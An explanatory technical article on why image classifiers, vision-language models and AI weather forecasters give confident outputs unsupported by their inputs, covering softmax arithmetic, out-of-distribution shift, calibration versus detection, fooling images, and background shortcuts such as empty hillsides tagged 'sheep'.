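# Confident outputs without evidence in vision and forecasting models: unfamiliar inputs, calibration and detection

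## What it means for a model to be confident without evidence

Machine-learning models that label photographs, answer questions about medical scans or forecast the weather return an answer whether or not the input supports one. A model is confident without evidence when it gives an answer a high probability, or words it with certainty, and nothing in the input supports that answer. Microsoft's image-tagging service tagged a photograph of a green landscape "sheep", but Janelle Shane of AI Weirdness (2018) zoomed all the way in and found none. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, gave the weather model FourCastNetv2 random numbers instead of a real atmosphere, and within 84 forecast hours its output had become a smooth, coherent map of air pressure.

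Neither case did any harm, but models of the same kinds are now used for serious work. Leading forecasting centres are putting AI weather models into operation, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues obtained diagnoses of melanoma and heart attack from Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model (one that takes pictures and text and replies in text), without giving it any picture.

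### From an input to an answer

An image classifier works from a closed list of labels and spreads one unit of probability over that list. The photograph arrives as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Layer after layer of arithmetic, with weights that training has fixed, condenses the grid into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each label. That sum is the label's logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

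pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the labels sheep, dog and cat receive logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier outputs "sheep". Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label, 93.6%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 therefore give the same percentages, although every label now has a low score. The probabilities compare the labels with one another but don't measure whether any of them fits.

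Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability p that the classifier gives to the correct label on each example, usually by minimizing −log p. Vision-language models apply the same softmax to a vocabulary for each token they write. Their users normally see only the text, so for these models confidence means how certain the wording sounds.

A global weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere. FourCastNetv2 represents that state as 73 variables, including temperature, wind and humidity at 13 pressure levels, at every point of a quarter-degree grid. The network computes the state six hours later, uses that output as its next input, and repeats this for as many steps as the user wants. FourCastNetv2 is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. That output is a single value for each variable, place and time, with no probability attached.

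Other forecasting models return probabilities directly. *MetNet* (2020) does this with what is in form a classifier, whose labels are ranges of rainfall rate. It divides the rate into 512 bins, each 0.2 mm per hour wide, with everything above 102.4 mm per hour in the last bin, and gives each bin a probability. The chance of rain above a threshold is the sum of the probabilities of the bins above it.

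An ensemble forecast runs a model many times and estimates the probability of an event from the share of runs in which it occurs. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain to a town, the chance of rain is 30%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics-based model with slightly different starting states and physical parameters each time (*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, 2025). GenCast, a learned model, draws the next state at random from a distribution that depends on the last two states, then continues from that draw. Each run is independent (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025).

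Forecasters treat disagreement among a model's runs as a measure of uncertainty, but the amount of disagreement depends on the model and can be wrong. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* collects findings that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny initial differences expected in a chaotic atmosphere, so close agreement among their runs is weak evidence that the forecast's uncertainty is low.

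All these systems are functions from numbers to numbers, and they return something for every input of the right shape. Softmax probabilities sum to one whether the image shows a sheep or static. A model can't decline to answer unless its designers add a way to do so. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces this to a closed-set assumption, under which the labels a model will meet in use are the ones it had in training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier that labels users' selfies as dishes.

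### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model's training distribution is the population of inputs that its training examples came from. For most AI weather models, it is several decades of global weather as recorded in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the past atmosphere. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different population.

An input can be new or rare without being OOD. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine weather models from 1 January 2021, a date after the training period of all of them except ECMWF's AIFS. The day was new to the others, but the climate was much the same as in their training data, and they were built to forecast such days. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may simply come from a thinly populated region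 of the training distribution, as an exceptionally cold morning would.

Researchers divide shifts from the training distribution into two types. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, but their correct labels are still among those the model can assign. Under semantic shift, some inputs have correct labels that the model cannot assign. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, and semantic shift as the appearance of labels for which P(y) was zero in training, where x is the input and y is its correct label.

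*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives night-time driving as an example of covariate shift, because the lighting changes but the categories of object on the road stay the same. For weather, Lizerbram and colleagues cite an experiment by Rackow and colleagues (2024), who started AI models from the atmospheres of a cooler pre-industrial climate and a warmer future one. The same physical laws govern how the atmosphere changes in all these climates. The models kept their skill, but their forecasts were biased towards the climate of their training data.

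To illustrate semantic shift in pictures, Li and colleagues imagine showing an aeroplane to a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog. The same problem can arise in a weather model that sorts its inputs into categories. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Passive Microwave Precipitation Retrievals* (2022) describes a network that uses softmax to sort satellite readings into three precipitation classes. If none of the three stands for hail, a hailstorm is a semantic shift for that network, which will still divide 100% of the probability among them. A model that forecasts temperature or pressure as a number has no list of categories, so the shift that matters for it is nearly always in the inputs.

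*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats the two types as independent, so they can occur together. For example, a driving system that has no label for bicycles and was trained only on daytime data might encounter a bicycle at night.

### How an answer comes to lack a basis

A model can be confident without evidence when its input is unfamiliar. Given a picture of an aeroplane, a cat-and-dog classifier still computes the features it learned only for telling cats from dogs. Li and colleagues note that it may confidently label the aeroplane as one of the two animals if the picture happens to have a trait that distinguishes them.

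A familiar input can provide as little evidence as an unfamiliar one. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, test for this by asking a model the same question with different images: the correct one, an all-black one, a genuine image of the same kind that belongs to another question, and one from another field. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient, for example, is an ordinary input for a medical model but provides no evidence about the right patient. The empty hillside tagged "sheep" is a similar case, since the scenery is common but nothing in it supports the label.

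In forecasting, the same thing happens as models predict further ahead. Today's atmosphere is an excellent basis for forecasting tomorrow's weather, but almost no basis for predicting rain on a particular afternoon three months away. A model can still produce a forecast for that afternoon. Lehmann and colleagues ran the models they tested two years ahead, in 2,920 six-hour steps. Some, including Microsoft's Aurora, still produced weather that suited the season long after the starting state had stopped being useful for predicting any particular day.

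Finally, the input may be missing. If an upload fails, for example, a model may receive a question about a picture without the picture. Ahmed and colleagues show that the standard training loss does not depend on how a model answers in this case, because the training data contain no examples of it. Training therefore does not penalise a fluent description of the missing image. Weather models can also have missing inputs. A network that expects 73 values at every grid point cannot run without all of them, so when a measurement fails, other software has to fill in a number, which the network processes like any other.

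These cases overlap. Random numbers are unlike any real atmosphere and also contain no information about one. A black image is technically an input, but it provides no more information than a missing image.

### When an answer without evidence is correct

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days in a given season. This long-run frequency is the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology. A forecaster who has no other information about tomorrow and announces a 30% chance of rain correctly expresses that ignorance, and about thirty of a hundred such days will be wet. A forecaster who announces 95% with the same information claims knowledge they don't have. Their forecasts imply about ninety-five wet days in a hundred, but only about thirty will be wet.

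If a model must give the same chance of rain every day in that town, the average penalty used in training is also lowest at 30%. Under the −log p rule (with natural logarithms), the penalty averages 0.61 per day for a constant forecast of 30% and 2.11 for a constant 95%.

Ahmed and colleagues prove the equivalent for questions about pictures. Among models that ignore the image, the one with the lowest training loss predicts answers according to their frequencies given the question alone. Its loss is higher than that of the best model that uses the image by exactly the amount of information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question reveals. This difference is very small when the questions partly reveal their answers.

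A model that returns a single value cannot express this kind of ignorance. If 10 mm of rain falls on 30% of days and none on the others, the best uninformed forecast under the common squared-error penalty is the average, 3 mm, even though that amount never falls. Written answers can express doubt with words like "perhaps", but models often leave them out. Asadi and colleagues count a reply as a mirage only if it describes the non-existent image with no sign of doubt.

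A base rate can also mislead if it comes from the wrong population. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind, and its answers named diseases far more often than normal findings. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because people keep the noteworthy images, and those end up in training collections. If so, the model reproduces the frequencies in a collection of interesting cases, and a patient whose upload failed comes from a different population.

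### Calibration and detection

When a model gives a confident answer, it is easy to confuse whether the model is calibrated with whether the input is familiar. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to determine whether a particular input belongs to the population the model was trained on. It typically scores each input for familiarity and rejects those below a threshold.

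A system can be well calibrated without being able to detect unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but would also announce 30% if given a table of random numbers. A classifier could have a flawless detector for unfamiliar inputs and still report 99% confidence on familiar photographs when it gets only 80% of them right.

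Li and colleagues argue that much work on detection has mistaken doubt about the label for a sign of an unfamiliar input. A classifier can be uncertain about a photograph from the training population because it shows several objects and more than one label is correct. It can also give a confident label to an image of bare stripes, which comes from outside that population.

Calibration cannot replace detection under semantic shift, even in principle. Every answer the cat-and-dog classifier can give about an aeroplane is wrong, so its confidence would have to be zero to match the frequency of correct answers. But the largest softmax probability is never below 50% with two labels, or below 1/K with K labels, so the classifier can avoid an overconfident answer only by rejecting the picture.

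Detection does not help with the wrong patient's X-ray, because that X-ray comes from the training population in every respect. A detector that works as intended will accept it, and the model's answer is then justified only if its confidence drops to what the question alone supports.

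## Why classifiers give high confidence to inputs unlike their training data

Because the softmax uses only the differences between logits, the confidence of a classifier with two labels comes down to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where p is the confidence and d is the gap, the higher logit minus the lower one. Logits of 2 and 0 give 88%, and logits of 6 and 0 give 99.75%. Logits of −8 and −14 also give 99.75%, although both are strongly negative.

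Training does not correct this. The loss, −log p, depends on the logits only through p, so raising or lowering every logit by 10 leaves it unchanged. A network can therefore learn the right differences between logits without learning how low they should all be for an image that shows none of the objects.

Each one-unit increase in the gap between the top logit and the others multiplies the odds in favour of the top label by about 2.7. With two labels, a gap of 4.6 gives 99% confidence and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%. With 1,000 labels, 99% confidence requires a gap of 11.5 if the other 999 logits are equal. An unfamiliar input gets a confident label whenever it produces a large enough gap. This can happen when the input contains a trait that the network learned to use, or when its values are far larger than those in the training data.

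### Traits that separate the known classes

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias, so a cat-and-dog classifier's gap in favour of "cat" is

z_cat − z_dog = (w_cat − w_dog) · φ(x) + (b_cat − b_dog)

where φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and w and b are each label's weights and bias. A feature affects the gap only if its weights for the two labels differ. Fur does not help to tell cats from dogs, since both have it, so training gives the network no reason to register fur. An object without fur then loses nothing by lacking it.

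Suppose the network has a feature for pointed outlines, which counts towards "cat" because of the ears, and a feature for long muzzles, which counts towards "dog". Each has a weight of 3. If an aeroplane's tail fin and wing tips give the outline feature a value of 2 and the muzzle feature is 0, the logits are 6 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and the network labels the aeroplane "cat" with 99.75% confidence. It has no feature for engines or windows that could count against that label, because neither helps tell cats from dogs.

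High accuracy on the original task does not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because a network could sort every cat and dog correctly using only the features that separate the two. Li and colleagues describe the same risk for a network trained to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog matches some of the features that separate the vehicles. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

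### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labels with near-certainty. They used LeNet and AlexNet, two well-known networks of the time. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 MNIST training images, and AlexNet had learned 1,000 object classes from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

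Their search imitated evolution. It altered an image at random, passed the result to the network, and kept it if the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had received. In one version, it altered each pixel independently, which produced images like television static. In the other, it evolved a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns.

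Both versions of the search easily fooled the digit network. Within 200 generations, its median confidence was 99.99% for images that look nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only 21.59%, although the search reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

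Many of the patterns contain a trait of the class that AlexNet assigned. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from images, the confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had raised it even where a real object would have only one or two. They concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized details rather than the overall structure of objects.

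According to Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier learns to estimate the probability of each label given an image, p(y|x), by dividing the whole space of possible images among its labels. The region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence even if it is nowhere near a photograph. They suggested that a model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, might give such images lower confidence.

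Some of the images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same top label as another network, GoogLeNet, to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. When the search tried to raise the average confidence of three different networks at once, that average reached 90% or more for 231 classes after 4,000 generations. Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class made AlexNet much harder to fool but left the digit network as vulnerable as before.

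A search of this kind finds the worst cases, so it cannot show how a classifier treats a typical strange image. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) instead fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

### Networks whose confidence grows with distance

In one large family of networks, high confidence far from the training data follows mathematically from the design. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof covers networks with the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with max and average pooling.

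Such a network is piecewise linear. For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units share one formula for the logits,

f(x) = Vx + a

where the matrix V has one row per label and a holds one constant per label. Each pattern covers a region of the input space with flat sides, and a finite number of units allows only a finite number of regions.

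According to the theorem, as an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the network's confidence in some label approaches 100% for almost every x, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows.

The proof follows the straight ray from the origin through x. Every region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of label k at the point αx is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is that label's row of V. As α increases, the logit with the largest slope vₖ·x eventually exceeds all the others by gaps that grow linearly with α, so the softmax confidence in that label approaches 100%.

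The word "almost" excludes directions in which two labels tie for the steepest slope. Together, these directions have zero volume. The condition on V excludes regions where the logits of two labels rise or fall together everywhere. For example, if every unit in a layer were off and no connection bypassed that layer, all the rows of V would be zero and the confidence would stay constant along the ray. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the condition unless its output were constant.

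A network with a single input illustrates the proof. Its two ReLUs, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 2 − x), are the logits of labels A and B, and its training inputs all lay between 0 and 3. At x = 1.5, both logits are 0.5, so the confidence is 50%. Above x = 2, the logit of B is 0 and the gap between the logits is x − 1. The confidence in A is therefore 88% at x = 3, 99.75% at x = 7 and 99.995% at x = 11. The network becomes more confident the further x moves beyond the training inputs. Dividing the logits by a fixed constant, a common correction for overconfidence, would slow this growth but not stop it.

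Not every classifier behaves like this. A radial-basis network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points xₗ:

zₖ = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so the gaps close and the probability spreads evenly over the K labels. Hein and colleagues prove that every label's probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

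r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two labels. For two labels with γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities between 49% and 51%. Both kinds of network use the softmax, so the runaway confidence of ReLU networks comes from the way their logits grow.

### From the theorem to pictures

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be brightened without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore generated images of uniform random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and measured how much they had to multiply those values before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), and 28.1 for one trained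 on photographs of house numbers.

Most of these images had values above 1, so they were no longer valid pictures. When Hein and colleagues brought the values back into the valid range, each of the normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. These networks can therefore be extremely confident even when a camera could have produced every value in the image. As an example of such an image, multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and cutting it off at 1 sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with dark and coloured specks.

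More recent measurements show how much the response to strange pictures varies between networks. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, propose a way of training with artificial outliers, and for comparison they report the average confidence of normally trained networks:

| Training data | Own test images | Images from another dataset | Noise images | Uniform random noise |
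|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 59% (clothing) | 11% | 27% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97% | 78% (digits) | 92% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 98% | 84% (house numbers) | 86% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 83% | 48% (house numbers) | 92% | 75% |

With ten labels, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so the digit network's 11% on noise images indicates almost complete uncertainty. The clothing network also has ten labels and takes small grey images, but its average confidence on noise is 92%. The CIFAR-100 network gives higher confidence to noise than to its own test images.

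Confidence on noise varies between classifiers, even among those trained on digits. The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested gave noise 91% confidence, while the one that Hein and colleagues trained averaged 46%. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of noise. Hein and colleagues' network averaged 100% when they used a search to change each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence.

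### Drift towards the best constant answer

Most of the table's averages for unfamiliar images are below the network's average on its own test images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this reflects a general tendency. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards one fixed answer, which is close to the best one it could give without any input.

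For a classifier, this constant prediction is the base rate of each label in the training data. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average of the training values. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes it as the more cautious prediction for many common training losses. A digit classifier that had fully reverted to it would give each digit a probability of about 10%.

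Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets with three training losses. Their unfamiliar inputs included noisy and blurred pictures, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each set was, they trained a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant answer. The more easily the small model could separate the two sets, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

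Kang and colleagues found a likely cause inside the networks. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly only to the few directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar image's features lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens with each layer, and the final output comes mainly from the biases. When the researchers computed the output of late layers with the incoming features set to zero, it closely matched the best constant answer.

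Suppose that the biases in the formula for the gap are equal and that a familiar image of a cat produces a gap of 6, which gives a confidence of 99.75%. If an unfamiliar image produces features a third as large in the same proportions, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. The confidence falls to 50% only when the features are all zero. A network can therefore be less confident on unfamiliar images and still be far too confident. The CIFAR-10 network in the table, for example, gives house numbers a confidence of 84%.

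Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty increased on unfamiliar inputs, as a return to the best constant answer would require. If unfamiliar inputs made all outputs smaller, a classifier would also become less confident, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the predicted uncertainty would then have decreased.

They also report exceptions. When they deliberately altered digits to mislead a classifier, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs gave estimates closer to the constant when they blurred the faces, but higher estimates, further from the constant, when they added scattered bright and dark pixels. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, this is another example of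 the shared-feature mechanism, because the noise happened to contain a trait that the network used.

### Why the theorem and the drift are compatible

One network can satisfy both the theorem of Hein and colleagues and the findings of Kang and colleagues, because they concern different inputs. The theorem applies when an input's direction stays fixed and its size grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of pictures whose pixel values stayed in the normal range, and their mathematical analysis covers only inputs of length 1 or less.

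In a ReLU network without biases, the type that Kang and colleagues analyse, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Suppose an unfamiliar picture matches almost none of the learned directions and produces a gap of only 0.1. The confidence is 52%, close to the constant answer for two equally common labels. Multiplying every value in the picture by 60 raises the gap to 6 and the confidence to 99.75%. The network gives a cautious answer for the picture at its original scale, and the theorem describes what happens as the values grow.

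The two results therefore apply to different kinds of shift. The theorem is relevant when inputs leave the range of the training data, for example because a sensor fails or a scene is far too bright. The drift towards the constant is most likely when a change such as blur, rotation or a new artistic style weakens the patterns that the network learned. Neither result covers an input that contains one of those patterns without the object it belongs to, because such an input can have ordinary pixel values and still produce large features.

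Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, so their results are weaker evidence about semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the training classes, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers are less confident on average about unfamiliar inputs, which is why they proposed using the largest softmax probability to detect them. But a minority of unfamiliar inputs can still get near-certain labels even when average confidence is lower.

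### Layer normalisation and vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Hein and colleagues' proof does not cover them because they contain layer normalisation, which is not piecewise linear. This operation subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation. It turns 1, 2 and 3 into the same values as 60, 120 and 180, about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so much of the effect of a larger input disappears at that step.

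*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes the result of training calculable. It considers the network's output averaged over the random weights from which training starts. Without layer normalisation, for some training sets, this average grows without limit as inputs move away from the training data. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average below a fixed bound for every input.

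Small real networks behaved as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in that property among the larger proteins, while networks without it explained 31%. On proteins of the sizes used in training, the figures were about 60% and 58%.

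The guarantee of bounded outputs is weaker for classifiers than it may appear, because it assumes a network trained with squared error to predict a single number. It also depends on how training arrives at the weights, since Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data well and still allow unlimited outputs. Even with bounded outputs, a classifier can report 99.9% confidence in a wrong answer if the bound allows a gap of 6.9 between two labels' scores.

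Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why Kang and colleagues saw so little runaway growth. Their proof that outputs can grow without limit uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. When inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs are nearly at right angles. The idealised network is then roughly constant for inputs of moderate size, even though most of that region lies outside the training data.

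There is little direct evidence on whether vision transformers drift towards the constant. Kang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks on images, and their one transformer classified written product reviews. To make the shift from the training data larger, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had classified wrongly. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection could by itself produce part of the drift.

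Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, including vision transformers, and their results suggest that any drift is too small to rely on. When they set a certainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, averaged over models, datasets and measures of certainty.

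## How background scenery produces a label for an absent object

A classifier can also give a confident label to an ordinary photograph that doesn't contain the labelled object. This happens when objects and scenery appear together in the training data. If sheep nearly always appear on grass, a network lowers its training loss by using grass as evidence of sheep. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation, because it ties a label to something that isn't part of the labelled object and may not hold outside the training data. They call a network's reliance on such links shortcut learning.

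### Why training rewards the use of scenery

Suppose a network learns to tag sheep from 1,000 photographs with these invented counts:

| | Green hillside | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No sheep | 5 | 895 | 900 |

Empty hillsides are rare here because people tend to photograph a hillside when there is something on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a hillside picture contains sheep:

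P(sheep | hillside) = P(hillside | sheep) × P(sheep) / P(hillside) = 0.95 × 0.10 / 0.10 = 95%

For a picture taken elsewhere, the probability is 5 in 900, or 0.6%. Under the −log p rule, a network that always gave the base rate of 10% would have an average penalty of 0.33. A network that used only the scenery would average 0.05 without learning what a sheep looks like.

Sheep in photographs are often small, distant or half hidden, so a network labels them more accurately if it uses the scenery as well as the animal's appearance. Suppose it finds a woolly texture in half of the photographs with sheep and in 1% of the others, whatever the scenery. A hillside alone makes the odds of sheep 19 to 1. Finding no wool there roughly halves the odds, leaving a probability of 91%. On a beach, the odds start at 5 to 895. Finding wool multiplies them by 50, but the probability is still only 22%. The network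 therefore labels the empty hill as containing sheep and misses the sheep on the beach, though each answer is the more probable one given the training counts. Scenery would matter less if the network recognised sheep more reliably. If it found wool in 99.9% of sheep photographs, the probability of sheep on the empty hill would be about 2%.

Now suppose that hikers upload 1,000 photographs. As before, 100 show sheep, 95 of them on hillsides, but 380 of the other 900 show empty hillsides. The probability of sheep on a hillside is now 95 in 475, or 20%. A network that uses only scenery still assigns a 95% probability of sheep to all 475 hillside pictures, and 380 of those tags are wrong. Its average penalty rises to 1.17, more than three times that of the network that ignores the pictures. The penalty rises because empty hillsides are more common, even though the base rate of sheep is the same.

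### Sheep on empty hills

Janelle Shane gave the same explanation for the "sheep" tags that Microsoft's service gave to empty scenery. On AI Weirdness, she reported that the service tagged every grassy, treeless landscape she showed it with "sheep". Sheep had been near one of the places, but none were in the picture. The service also tagged that picture "rainbow", which Shane attributed to the wet weather.

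The programs mislabeled sheep in unusual places, labeling them as cats indoors and as dogs when someone held them. They labeled sheep painted orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. Shane used another program, NeuralTalk2, for most of her wider collection of mistakes, so some of these may not be errors of Microsoft's service. She also inferred her explanation from the mistakes themselves, and gives no counts from the training photographs or error rates.

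### Experiments with changed backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how a new location affects a classifier's accuracy, using images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically from a fixed position. They trained the classifier on 13,553 images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and at nine new locations in the same region with similar animals. It mislabelled 19% of the images from the familiar locations and 41% of those from the new ones.

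When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping removes most of the background, which suggests that the background was causing errors, but it also makes the animal larger in the picture. The error rate was still higher at new locations, where lighting, cameras and viewing angles could also differ, so scenery is probably only part of the cause. They also showed three pictures of cows to Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags, all at 97% or more, included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

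In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other scenes. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. In one test set, each object's new background came from another picture of its own class. In a second set, the background came from a random class. Both sets had the same rough edges around the objects, so the difference in accuracy measured the effect of the background's class. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower on the second set for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

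In the same study, Xiao and colleagues covered each object with repeated strips of its surroundings and had networks trained on ordinary photographs label the results. The nine-class networks chose the missing object's class 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from the size of the covered patch, because a network trained only on objects against black reached about 23%. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network choose the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made a network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects "insect".

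Training on randomly swapped backgrounds removed most of the dependence on background. Accuracy on pictures without objects fell to 15%, and accuracy on mismatched pictures rose by 17 points. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, as expected from the sheep arithmetic, because a network that stops using a helpful cue does worse wherever the cue still holds.

### Confidence in a handful of pixels

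A classifier can also find strong evidence for a class in pixels that, unlike a hillside, mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this overinterpretation. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a classifier confident. Their method repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, and stops before the confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

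When networks had labelled CIFAR-10 pictures with at least 99% confidence, they needed on average fewer than 5% of the pixels, about 50 out of 1,024, to stay that confident. Four people who tried to label pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people shown whole pictures. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of a picture's pixels for 90% confidence, and those pixels often lay near the borders. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they were sky.

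To test whether the search merely exploits quirks of one network, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the reduced pictures. One type of network reached 92.5% accuracy on reduced test pictures, the same as networks trained and tested on whole pictures. It reached only 50% with 5% of the pixels chosen at random. The researchers concluded that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset.

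That conclusion may be too strong. The search keeps whichever pixels support the label that a network has already chosen, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels could indicate the label. Networks trained only on whole pictures were only 26% to 29% accurate on pixels selected for a different network. The experiment does show directly that a classifier can be nearly certain when no part of the object is visible, and that its accuracy on whole test pictures doesn't reveal this.

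### X-rays that identify the hospital

In medical imaging, the "scenery" can be marks of the hospital where the image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

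A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone placed a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 86% of the time.

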